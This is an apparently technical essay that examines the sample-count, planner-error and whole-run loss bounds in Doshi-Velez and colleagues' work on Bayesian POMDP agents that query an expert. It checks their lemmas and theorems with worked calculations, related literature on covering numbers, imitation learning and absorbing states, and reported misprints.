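The table shows how the count rises in the running example as the belief points get sparser. The last column is the number of points per model for a problem with two states, if the designer spaces them evenly. (All figures are own calculations.)

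| δ_B | Planner's error | Left for sampling | Models | Points per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003125 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1,066 | 3,200 |
| 0.000625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,397 | 1,600 |
| 0.0009375 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9,587 | 1,067 |
| 0.001125 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 59,915 | 889 |
| 0.00125 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough | 800 |

The limit in the last row is δ_B = ξ(1 − γ)²/(2(Rmax − Rmin)). Once δ_B reaches it, the planner's error could use up the whole allowance, and no number of sampled models restores the guarantee. Anyone who applies the formula for the number of models has to check this separately, because the squared difference in its denominator turns a negative allowance into a positive number. With 500 evenly spaced points in a two-state problem, δ_B is 0.002 and the planner's error could reach 1.6. The formula still returns 1,665 models, a plausible but meaningless result (own calculation).

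The discount factor affects both parts. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the limit on δ_B from 0.00125 to 0.00005. At half the limit, the agent in the two-state problem then needs about 60,000 models with 40,000 points each, up from 2,397 models with 1,600 points each. That is 625 times as many points in total (own calculation).

Splitting the allowance evenly between the two errors is reasonable for two states. The time for a backup grows roughly with the square of the number of points, because the planner compares the vectors from all points at each point, and an even split then minimizes the total work. With more states, it is better to give the planner a larger share, because adding belief points then takes much more computation than adding models. For |S| states, the best share for the planner is (|S| − 1)/|S| (own derivation).

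### How many belief points a density requires

With two states a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and 1,600 points cover it. Each further state adds a dimension. The volume of the whole belief space, divided by the volume within distance δ_B of one point, gives a minimum number of points:

(2/δ_B)^d / C(2d, d), with d = |S| − 1

where C(2d, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from 2d. At the density used above, δ_B = 0.000625, this gives the following numbers (own derivation and calculation).

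| States | Belief points needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1.7 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 26 | 3 × 10⁷³ |

The last row has as many states as the largest problem that Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested. No computer could store that many points, so the bound is useful for problems of this size only if it does not require the points to cover the whole belief space.

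An agent that starts from a known belief can reach only some other beliefs. Pineau and colleagues point out that their bound still holds if density is measured over these reachable beliefs alone, as it is in Lemma 6.1.

Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, measure the size of the reachable set by its covering number, the smallest number of points such that every reachable belief is within a given distance of one. They prove that a planner can approximate the value of the starting belief in time polynomial in this number. Their algorithm searches forward through possible actions and observations. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value instead of searching further. For an error of at most 0.25 in the running example, "close" means within 0.00033, and the search must go 99 steps deep (own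 calculation from their formulas).

Hsu and colleagues' main example is Tag, a problem with 870 states in which a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells. Researchers considered it very hard when they introduced it, but two years later a point-based planner found an approximate solution in under a minute. Hsu and colleagues found that the space of reachable beliefs has at least 860 dimensions, so low dimensionality does not explain this result. They argue that the problem is easier because the robot always knows its own position. Each belief therefore covers only about 29 possible positions of the target, and the belief space resembles a collection of 29-dimensional spaces.

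Knowing the robot's position lowers their upper limit on the covering number from about 10³⁴²⁷ to about 10⁷³ at a coarse distance of 0.1 (own calculation from their formula). The bound is still far from practical, so knowing the position cannot by itself explain how the problem was solved in under a minute.

An agent that follows a good policy visits even fewer beliefs. However, Hsu and colleagues prove that approximating the value to within a given percentage is NP-hard even when the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy have a small covering number. The problem becomes easy if the planner is given a suitable cover of those beliefs, so the difficulty lies in finding out which beliefs to cover.

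Much of this may not carry over to sampled models. If a designer uses a flat prior, as in the 2012 experiments, every transition and observation in a sampled model has positive probability. No part of the state is then fully observed in any sampled model, even if it is in the true one, and the saving found in Tag disappears unless the designer builds full observability into the prior. Hsu and colleagues also found that uninformative observations and imprecise actions reduce the covering number by keeping the beliefs smooth. Random models tend to have both, which may offset some of the loss.

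#### Sparser points for distant beliefs

Discounting suggests another saving. If the agent can reach a belief only after many steps, an error there has little effect on the value of the starting belief. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, use this to let the spacing vary. They define a belief's discounted reachability as γᴸ, where L is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get there, and allow the spacing to grow as γᴸ shrinks. A parameter p between 0 and 1 controls how fast. With p = 0 the spacing is uniform. The bound on the error becomes

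(Rmax − Rmin) δₚ / (1 − γ^(1−p))²

where δₚ is the weighted spacing. (The paper defines δₚ by dividing each distance by γᴸ to the power p. This would require denser points at distant beliefs, the opposite of what the text describes. The proofs work if one multiplies instead, and the figures below assume this.)

Smith and Simmons point out that a higher p also makes the bound looser. With γ = 0.95, setting p = 0.5 raises the factor multiplying the spacing from 400 to about 1,560. Points near the starting belief therefore have to be 3.9 times as dense as before, and the spacing becomes wider than the uniform one only for beliefs at least 54 steps away. Part of this loss can be avoided because the slope of the value function does not depend on how the distances are weighted, so one of the two factors in the denominator can stay at 1 − γ. The points then have to be only twice as dense near the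 start, and the spacing becomes wider than the uniform one after 27 steps (own derivation and calculation).

Another drawback is that the bound limits the error at the starting belief and allows larger errors further away, while this agent needs an accurate risk estimate at its current belief. To use the bound at every step, the agent would have to keep replanning from its current belief.

Beliefs might also matter less if they are unlikely, not only if they are far away. Smith and Simmons tried to build this into the analysis, but their convergence proof did not work. They report that treating all possible transitions alike hurts performance in practice.

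#### Newer results

Later work confirmed that the covering number is useful but did not make it small. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that, on several small benchmarks, the covering number predicts the difficulty of planning and learning far better than the number of states does. *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-based POMDP Planning* (2014) extends the analysis to the beliefs a planner can reach when a heuristic guides its search. The covering number of a given problem is usually unknown. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical quantity that can be computed explicitly only in certain cases.

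Other work avoids covering the belief space evenly. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) compares two classical approaches for a task of H steps. A grid over all beliefs takes time exponential in the number of states, and a search through all histories takes time exponential in H. The paper shows that if observations are informative enough, the agent can discard all but its most recent actions and observations and still compute nearly the right belief. It then needs only one belief point for each possible recent history, and the required history length grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The running time is quasipolynomial, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

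"Informative enough" here means that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. This is impossible if there are fewer observations than states, because some different beliefs then predict the same observations. Of the six test problems in the journal paper by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, only the two-state one has as many observations as states. The result therefore cannot apply to the other five (own derivation).

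*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a planning algorithm with a similar running time for a setting where the agent's history sometimes reveals the state exactly. If the time of the last revelation is known, the recent history determines the agent's belief about the current state. The agent may be unsure of that time, so the planner must also track a probability for each possible time. It rounds these probabilities to limit the number of distinct values.

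Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, use covering numbers to study how much recorded data one needs to estimate the value of a new policy. If every history counts as a separate case, the amount can grow exponentially with the length of the task. They treat histories with similar beliefs as the same case, so in the worst case the amount depends on the covering number instead. This works only if the policy's value changes smoothly with the belief. The value of an optimal policy always does, by the same slope argument as above. For an arbitrary policy, Zhu and Lu have to assume this smoothness, and the slope may be extremely steep.

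### Where the algorithm departs from the lemmas

The agent that Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested doesn't satisfy all the conditions of their lemmas. Its samples are not independent, it estimates the risk of several actions at once, and it stops planning early.

#### Dependent and weighted samples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but the journal version draws its models by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each sample by modifying the previous one. It samples a sequence of states that the agent might have passed through, given a set of transition and observation probabilities, then samples new probabilities given that sequence, and repeats. Successive samples resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

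Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one would have to compute the effective number of samples, but they don't do so. By a common approximation, if the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.9 and falls off geometrically with distance, 600 samples are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. The agent would then need 11,400 samples to match 600 independent ones. This need not add much computation, since most of it goes into solving models rather than drawing them. The agent could run the chain for 30,000 steps and solve only every fiftieth model (own calculation). More samples don't help, however, if the chain stays in one region of the model space.

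The expert's answers reduce the effective number of models further, because they make the models' weights unequal. Suppose that 10% of the models agree with five answers and the rest with none of them. With the researchers' error probability of 0.3, 600 models are then equivalent to about 76 equally weighted ones (own calculation, from the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that when only a few models keep a high weight, the risk may look smaller than it is. Each action's loss depends on how much the models disagree about the best action, and a few similar models will mostly agree. The agent therefore draws new models every 100 interactions, and sooner if all the weights become too low.

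The rewards need a separate correction because the agent does not draw them from the prior alone. Depending on how well the best earlier model matched the expert's answers, it may use a distribution that favors the rewards in its previous samples. To correct for this, each model's weight should include the ratio of its probability under the prior to its probability under the distribution actually used. The published weight includes only the probability of the expert's answers, so the weighted samples apparently do not represent the model posterior exactly, however many there are.

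#### Several actions and many steps

Lemma 6.3 covers the risk of one action chosen in advance. Picking the action with the lowest estimate favours those whose risk the agent has underestimated, so the estimates for all actions must hold at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the failure probability by the number of actions. With five actions, ln(1/0.05) becomes ln(5/0.05), and the count rises from 600 to 922 (own calculation).

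The failure probability also applies to only one decision. Extending it to all 5,000 interactions of a run would take about 2,600 models, again with a perfect planner (own calculation). The increase is modest because the required number of models grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions, but the calculation assumes that the agent draws fresh models for every decision. In the experiments, it used one set for up to 100 interactions. The situations the agent gets into then depend on the same models it uses to judge them, and if the set does not capture a danger, the agent may overlook it repeatedly until it draws a new set.

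#### Stopping after 25 backups

The bound on the planner's error compares point-based planning with exact planning over the same number of backups. Pineau and colleagues give a separate bound for the error from stopping after t backups instead of running infinitely many, which is at most γᵗ times the error of the starting values. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite only the first bound in Lemma 6.1.

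In the experiments, the planner performs 25 backups. With γ = 0.95, the omitted factor is 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28. If the planner starts from 0 and the true value is 20, its estimate is still 5.5 too low after 25 backups, far more than the risk threshold of 1, even with perfectly dense belief points (own calculation).

The error from stopping early is largest for losses that last forever, and it can change what the agent does. Suppose again that an action loses all 20 with probability 0.06, so its Bayes risk is 1.2 and the agent should ask. A planner that counts only 25 steps of reward calculates a loss of 14.5 instead of 20. This lowers the computed risk to 0.87, and the agent takes the action without asking.

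More backups solve the problem with a moderate amount of extra computation. The planner needs 117 backups to bring the omitted error in the difference between two values below 0.1 (own calculation). Pineau and colleagues suggest stopping once γᵗ(Rmax − Rmin) is below the desired error, but this limits only the reward lost in a single step, not the total. With a desired error of 0.1, the planner could stop after 45 backups, when a value may still be off by 2. Dividing the left side by 1 − γ gives the correct condition.

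### An estimate accurate to ξ is not accurate enough

When its conditions hold, Lemma 6.3 ensures that the estimated risk of a single action is within ξ of the true risk. The agent acts when the estimate is at most ξ, so the true risk may be as high as 2ξ. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say after the proof that the lemma keeps this risk below ξ, which does not follow. In the running example, an action with a true risk of 1.9 could have an estimate of 0.95, and the agent would take it without asking.

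The agent can correct for this by asking earlier. If its estimates are accurate to ε, it should ask whenever the lowest risk estimate exceeds ξ − ε. Every action it takes on its own then has a true risk of at most ξ, except with the failure probability. The estimates also have to become more accurate, because with ε = ξ the threshold would be 0 and the agent would almost always ask.

The corrected rule leads to some unnecessary queries, because an action with a true risk below ξ may have an estimate above the lowered threshold. The table compares the two costs for one action and a perfect planner (own calculations).

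| Accuracy ε | Agent asks if the estimate exceeds | Unnecessary queries possible when the true risk is | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Between 0 and 1 | 2,397 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Between 0.5 and 1 | 9,587 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Between 0.8 and 1 | 59,915 |

The designer can therefore use computation to save some of the expert's time, though each halving of ε quadruples the number of models.

An imperfect planner raises these figures further. Suppose ε = 0.5, half of it is allotted to the planner, and the guarantee must hold for five actions at once. In a problem with two states, keeping the true risk of one decision below 1 then takes 14,737 independent models with 3,200 belief points each, or about 47 million points in total (own calculation). If that is too much computation, a designer can keep the original rule and its smaller count, but the threshold then limits the true risk to 2ξ.

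## Absorbing states and the loss over a whole run

The bounds so far keep the loss of a single decision below ξ, except with probability δ. Over thousands of decisions, small losses can add up, and the agent will eventually misjudge a risk badly. Theorem 6.4 in the journal version accounts for both effects in a lower bound on the agent's total discounted reward.

### Adding up the losses

Imagine that the agent acts for t steps and then hands over to an optimal controller that knows the true model. If it hands over one step later, it makes one more decision itself, and the expected total falls by the loss of that decision times γᵗ. Moving the handover back one step at a time, from the start of the run to the end, gives

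V* − V′ = L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …

where V* is the value of the optimal policy, V′ is the value the agent achieves, and Lₜ is the expected loss of its decision at step t. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a general version of this identity, known as the performance difference lemma. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the same handover argument for tasks of fixed length.

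If the expected loss of each decision is at most ξ, the expected total discounted loss is at most ξ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ξ/(1 − γ). The bound also holds when the model is unknown, because averaging each loss over the model posterior gives a Bayes risk. It includes steps on which the agent asks the expert, since asking adds a loss of ξ and a perfect expert's action adds none (own derivation).

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define V* as the value of the optimal policy under the true model, but later describe the optimal policy as the one that decides best given the uncertainty (the Bayes-optimal policy). The bound holds under both definitions. An agent that knows the true model earns, on average, at least as much as the Bayes-optimal policy, so a limit on the loss relative to that agent also limits the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy (own derivation).

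### The two-state chain

When the agent misjudges a risk, its loss may be far greater than ξ. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the mistake takes the agent to an absorbing state where it receives Rmin forever. They model the run as a chain with two states. In the normal state the agent earns R − ξ per step, where R is the reward under the optimal policy, and at each step it falls into the absorbing state with probability δ. The values of the two states are

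V₁ = R − ξ + γ[(1 − δ)V₁ + δV₂]

V₂ = Rmin + γV₂

The second equation gives V₂ = Rmin/(1 − γ). Putting this into the first gives

V₁ = (R − ξ + γδRmin/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The agent can already fall with its first action, so its expected value at the start is V′ = (1 − δ)V₁ + δV₂. With V* = R/(1 − γ), this simplifies to the bound in the theorem:

V′ = η(V* − ξ/(1 − γ)) + (1 − η)Rmin/(1 − γ)

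η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The bound is a weighted average of two values, one for an agent that loses ξ at every step and one for an agent that gets Rmin from the start. Discounting has the same effect on expected reward as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, and the weight η is the probability that such a run ends before the agent falls (own derivation). With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, either is about equally likely to happen first, so η is close to one half.

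The journal version contains two misprints. The theorem describes an agent whose action is within ξ of the optimum "with probability δ", which should be 1 − δ. As printed, the theorem would give a more reliable agent a weaker guarantee. The equation for the chain also lacks the factor γ, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues included in 2008. Without it, the second line would be V₂ = Rmin + V₂, which has no solution unless Rmin is 0. The 2008 and journal versions give the same final formula, which follows from the equations with γ.

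The table gives η for several failure probabilities. The last column gives the number of sampled models the running example needs with a perfect planner and an allowed error of 1 (own calculations).

| δ | η at γ = 0.95 | η at γ = 0.99 | Models at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 922 |
| 0.0026 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1,191 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1,382 |
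| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 1,843 |

With a failure probability δ of 0.05 per decision, the agent can lose half its value over a run. To raise η to 0.95, the designer has to lower δ to about 0.0026. This only doubles the number of models, because the sampling formula depends on the logarithm of δ.

#### Rewards that come late

The step from R to V* = R/(1 − γ) assumes that the optimal policy earns the same reward at every step. If the reward comes late, the resulting guarantee is too high. Suppose a robot gets its whole reward on completing a 30-step task, and Rmin and ξ are both 0. It has to complete all 30 steps without falling, which it does with probability 0.95³⁰ = 0.21 if δ = 0.05. Its expected value is therefore 21% of the optimum, while the theorem guarantees 49% (own calculation).

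Subtracting the losses instead of multiplying V* by η gives a bound for any pattern of rewards:

V′ ≥ V* − ηξ/(1 − γ) − (1 − η)(Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ)

It agrees with the theorem when the optimal policy earns Rmax at every step (own derivation). For the robot with one late reward, it is correct but useless, because V* is smaller than the loss the bound allows.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) arrived at nearly the same chain from a different problem. They studied how far the value of a fixed policy can differ between two models that disagree slightly about the next state. Their bound also holds for any pattern of rewards, and they used a two-state example to prove that it cannot be improved. The agent stays in a rewarding state forever in one model, but in the other it has a small probability at each step of entering an absorbing state with no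 reward. For a probability of 0.05 and γ = 0.95, their largest possible loss is 9.74 out of 20. The chain of Doshi-Velez and colleagues gives 10.26 with ξ = 0, because their agent can enter the absorbing state before it earns its first reward (own calculations).

### What ξ costs over a run

In the running example, reducing δ is not enough to make the guarantee useful. With ξ = 1, the agent may lose 1 at every step, which is the most it can earn per step. With γ = 0.95, the discounted losses can add up to ξ/(1 − γ) = 20, the entire range of possible values. The theorem's lower bound on the value is therefore at most 0 for every δ, and even the worst policy achieves that.

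To keep this loss to a tenth of the range, the designer must lower ξ to 0.1 and the allowed error with it. This raises the number of models by a factor of 100, from 1,191 to about 119,000. If the true risk of every action stays below 0.1 and the optimal value is 20, the agent's value is at least 0.95 × (20 − 2) = 17.1 (own calculations).

To keep the true risk below ξ, the agent must also ask the expert before its estimate reaches ξ. If the designer makes the estimates accurate to half of ξ, the count quadruples again, to about 476,000. The planner's error must also shrink, and the limit on the belief-point density falls from 0.00125 to 0.000125 (own calculations).

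Over a whole run, a longer horizon requires more models, because the agent makes more decisions within the effective horizon and each must use a smaller share of the allowed loss. For a single decision, keeping the error to a fixed fraction of the largest possible loss takes the same number of models at every γ. For a whole run with γ = 0.99, holding the loss from ξ to a tenth of the range and η at 0.95 takes about 3.8 million models, before any correction for the threshold (own calculation).

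Lowering the threshold doesn't change the loss from each expert query. If that loss is 1 and the agent queries the expert whenever its risk exceeds 0.1, its own actions lose at most 2 in total, but every query adds a loss of 1, discounted by the delay. A low threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the agent soon stops querying (own derivation).

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent loses ξ at every step forever. An agent that learns should face most of its risks early. If only the first ten decisions carry risk and ξ = 1, the discounted total loss is at most 8 instead of 20 (own calculation). Theorem 6.4 does not use this because it includes no estimate of how fast the risk falls.

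The two parts of the bound also don't separate ordinary losses from permanent ones. Even an agent that estimates every risk perfectly accepts a 5% chance of losing all 20, because the Bayes risk is then exactly 1. It may therefore enter an absorbing state, and lowering δ does nothing to prevent that. With ξ = 0.1, the largest chance of that loss it accepts is 0.5% per decision (own calculation).

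### If the agent can escape

The absorbing state is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the agent leaves the bad state with probability e at each step and returns to normal. The equation for the bad state becomes

V₂ = Rmin + γ[(1 − e)V₂ + eV₁]

and subtracting it from the equation for V₁ gives the cost of one fall:

V₁ − V₂ = (R − ξ − Rmin) / (1 − γ(1 − δ − e))

Solving for V′ as before shows that failures reduce the agent's value by δ(V₁ − V₂)/(1 − γ). If δ is small, and R is set to Rmax and ξ to 0 to cover the worst case, this is approximately

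δ(Rmax − Rmin) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − e)))

The table applies the approximation to the running example (own derivation and calculations).

| Chance e of leaving per step | Cost of one fall, γ = 0.95 | Loss from failures, γ = 0.95 | The same with δ = 0.0026 | Loss from failures, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absorbing) | 20 | 400δ | 1.04 | 10,000δ |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 138δ | 0.36 | 917δ |
| 1 (one step) | 1 | 20δ | 0.05 | 100δ |

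The factor 1/(1 − γ) in every row is the agent's number of opportunities to fall, about 20 within the effective horizon. A fall that lasts one step loses one step's reward, while a permanent fall loses all the rewards the agent would still have earned, which are worth another 20 steps. Permanent falls therefore add a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon. With any fixed chance of escape, this growth eventually stops being quadratic. An agent with e = 0.1 is stuck for 10 steps on average, so the expected loss from a fall is at most 10 steps' reward, however close γ is to 1.

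The approximation overstates the loss when δ is large, because it counts new falls by an agent that has already fallen. With δ = 0.05 and no escape, it gives 20, while the exact chain gives 10.26. Lobel and Parr found the same fault in the standard bound for their problem. Its quadratic term is a straight-line approximation to the true worst case, and it can exceed the whole range of values when the error per step is larger than 1 − γ.

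The agent must sample more models if the bad state is absorbing. To keep the loss from failures at 1, it then needs δ = 0.0026, compared with 0.0076 if e = 0.1. This smaller δ alone raises the number of models from 976 to 1,191. The size of the largest possible loss affects this number much more. With e = 0.1, no single decision can lose more than 6.9, and using this range in the sampling formula reduces the number from 976 to 116 (own calculations).

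#### The same factor in imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has a closely related result. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Ross and colleagues bound its extra loss over T steps by T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a sum much like the one behind η. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if it never recovers, it loses all the remaining reward.

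If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, Ross and colleagues can replace the bound with uTε. Here u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. It corresponds to the loss from one fall in the table, and T corresponds to the effective horizon. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If not, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

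The loss therefore depends on whether the expert or the learner has to escape from a bad state. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has learned to predict its next action from its last one. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Any human driver could release the pedal, but for the car the state is close to absorbing. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) leaves open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly.

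The Bayesian agent can ask for help leaving a bad state, but the poor models that led it there may also keep it there until it samples new models. At γ = 0.95, being stuck for 50 steps causes 92% as much discounted loss as being stuck forever (own calculation). A state that isn't strictly absorbing can therefore cause nearly all the loss that the theorem allows for.

The second factor also comes from giving the agent a new chance to fail at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can avoid this factor even where mistakes are permanent, for a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same policy at every step. They train the learner with a logarithmic loss and bound how often a whole trajectory goes wrong, rather than bounding the errors in each action separately. The resulting loss over the run grows only in proportion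 to the length of the task. Their result does not carry over directly to the Bayesian agent, which changes its policy as it learns, but it suggests bounding the chance that the agent fails at any point during the run.

### Are absorbing states rare?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect the agent to do much better than Theorem 6.4 guarantees, "since most problems do not have an absorbing Rmin-state". This is reasonable for the small simulated problems they tested. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, take the opposite view of physical systems, arguing that most would break before they had explored much. Most methods for exploring an unknown environment assume that it is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own from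 a crash. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise criticises much of the field for making assumptions that rule out this problem.

Both sides may be right about their own cases. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues also assume that tasks restart periodically, either when the agent reaches its goal or after a certain number of steps. This conflicts with their theorem, because if every task restarts, no state is absorbing for longer than one task. In their experiments, a near-optimal policy needed 10 to 30 actions per task. If a fallen agent has a 1 in 20 chance of a restart at each step, the loss from a fall drops from 20 to 10.3 at γ = 0.95 and from 100 to 17 at γ = 0.99 (own calculations). The actual reduction is probably smaller, because a stuck agent never reaches its goal and has to wait for the step limit.

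The learning argument also depends on restarts. In 2008, Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed periodic resets to a start state among the conditions under which the agent's estimates of transitions and observations converge. An agent that is stuck forever sees nothing more of the rest of the environment and cannot meet this condition. But if the agent does restart, the theorem overstates the loss from falling into an absorbing state, which it describes correctly only when the agent stays stuck.

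A simulation can be restarted without effort, but someone has to carry a real robot back to the start or repair it. The agent takes this into account only if the reward function penalizes it. Suppose each repair carries a penalty of 100 and restores the robot after one step. With δ = 0.0026 and γ = 0.95, repairs add at most 0.0026 × 20 × 100 = 5.2 to the expected loss, about a hundred times what the lost step contributes (own calculation).

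#### What discounting hides

The theorem can also make permanent failure look less serious than it is. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but each trip has a 1% chance of someone destroying the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

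Discounting alone does not make the robot careful. With γ = 0.95 per time step and points counted on arrival, always taking the direct route is worth 131, and always taking the safe route is worth 45. The safe route is better only when γ is above 0.9992, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1,240 steps. On the direct route the robot lasts about 1,000 steps on average, so a planner with a much shorter horizon gives its destruction almost no weight (own calculations). Baumann and colleagues describe the connection between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

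The same thing happens with η. At γ = 0.95, a failure probability of 0.0026 per step gives a seemingly safe η of 0.95, but if every failure is permanent, the agent fails after 385 steps on average. In a run of 5,000 interactions, as in the 2012 experiments, it would almost certainly end up in the absorbing state and earn its normal reward on only about 8% of the steps. If it could leave the bad state with probability 0.1 per step, it would in the long run spend about 97% of its time in the normal state (own calculations).

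A designer who cares about the whole run needs to limit the chance of any fall. Spreading the failure probability over all 5,000 decisions limits the chance of a fall from misjudged risks, and requires only modestly more models. It is much harder to limit the dangers that the agent knowingly accepts because their Bayes risk is below ξ. If every one of the 5,000 decisions carried such a danger, ξ would have to be 0.0002 to keep their combined chance at 5%, and the sampling formula would require about 58 billion models (own calculations). Few decisions should carry that much danger in practice, since surviving an action is usually some evidence that it is safe, and the expert's answers rule out other dangers before the agent tries them.

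## How many expert queries are needed before the agent stops asking

Each expert query adds a loss of ξ, so a cautious agent does well only if it soon stops asking. In Theorem 6.5 of the journal version, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that an agent that runs forever makes only finitely many queries, but they don't say how many. The 2008 version gives a number for learning the rewards, which is in the millions for only five unknown rewards. Measuring how much the agent learns from each answer lowers this number to about 300 (own derivation).

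### The finiteness argument

The agent queries the expert only when no action is best in all of its models. If one action were best in every model, that action's Bayes risk would be 0 and the agent would take it without asking. The expert's answer to a query therefore always contradicts at least one model and rules it out. If there are finitely many models, the agent eventually has none left to rule out and stops asking.

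Rewards and probabilities can take any value in a range, however, which makes the number of models infinite. The 2008 version deals with this for the rewards by treating nearly equal models as one. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of a policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the agent gains or loses at most ε per step. Two models whose rewards all lie within (1 − γ)ξ of each other therefore give a policy values within ξ of each other. Doshi-Velez and colleagues take this as the smallest difference that matters. With d unknown rewards, they count at most

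((Rmax − Rmin)/((1 − γ)ξ))^d

distinct models. Since each query rules out at least one, this is also an upper bound on the number of queries.

In the running example, (1 − γ)ξ is 0.05, so each reward has 20 distinguishable levels. Five unknown rewards give 20⁵ = 3.2 million models, and the 130 rewards of the 26-state test problem give about 10¹⁶⁹ (own calculations). The query count also starts only after the agent has learned the transitions and observations. Until then, the only limit in the 2008 version is one query per interaction.

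The journal version extends the argument to transition probabilities. Around each model, it draws a ball of similar models in which the same policy has nearly the same value. In the running example, changing each reward by up to ε and the next-state probabilities by up to τ in total changes the value by at most 20ε + 380τ. Each ball can therefore include only very small changes in the transition probabilities. A two-state problem with three actions has six free transition probabilities, and covering their possible values takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ balls even if the rewards are known (own calculation). The bound on the change in value has no term for the observation probabilities, although they also affect a policy's value.

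### What one answer rules out

The proof assumes that an answer permanently eliminates any model it contradicts, but the agent that Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested only lowers the model's weight. Later answers can raise the weight again, so the same model can be contradicted any number of times, and the number of models no longer limits the number of queries. The proof also doesn't cover the queries that the agent had to make in the experiments whenever all its models had low weights, even if the risk was small.

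The argument has a gap even if the expert is perfect. Suppose that going left is worth 10.01 and going right 10.00 in one model, and the values are swapped in another. An answer of "left" rules out the second model but not the first, although the two are almost identical. One answer therefore need not rule out a whole ball of models, contrary to the claim in the proof.

For the rewards, the gap can be closed by using the size of the risk. The agent asks only when every action has a Bayes risk above ξ. Whichever action the expert names, there must then be a model, still possible until he answers, in which that action loses more than ξ. A loss is the difference between two values, so changing the rewards by ε changes it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In every model whose rewards are within (1 − γ)ξ/2 of the first one, the action still loses something, and the answer rules out all of these models together.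 The grid has to be twice as fine in each direction, which gives

(2(Rmax − Rmin)/((1 − γ)ξ))^d

or 102 million queries for five rewards instead of 3.2 million (own derivation).

This repair does not carry over directly to transitions and observations, because small differences there can build up in the state belief. Suppose a sensor is right 50% of the time in one model and 51% in another, and the state never changes. After 5,000 readings, 51% of which point to state 1, the belief is still at even odds under the first model, but the second gives state 1 a probability of 0.98 (own calculation). The best action may then be completely different under the two models.

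### How much the agent learns from an answer

Counting models one at a time doesn't account for how many of them each answer removes. Let L = (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ) be the largest possible loss, which is 20 in the running example. An action loses at most L in the models where it is wrong and nothing in the others, so its Bayes risk is at most L times the posterior probability that it is wrong. If the risk is above ξ, this probability is above ξ/L, which is 5% in the example.

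The agent asks only when the answer will rule out models that together hold more than 5% of the posterior, whichever action the expert names.

Suppose that there are N equally likely models, which differ only in their rewards. The agent never observes a reward, so only the expert's answers change the weights of these models. After t queries, at most N(1 − ξ/L)ᵗ of them are left. The true model is always among them, so this number cannot fall below 1, and

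t ≤ ln N / (−ln(1 − ξ/L)) ≤ (L/ξ) ln N

For the 3.2 million models of the reward grid, the first expression gives 292 queries and the simpler second one about 300 (own derivation).

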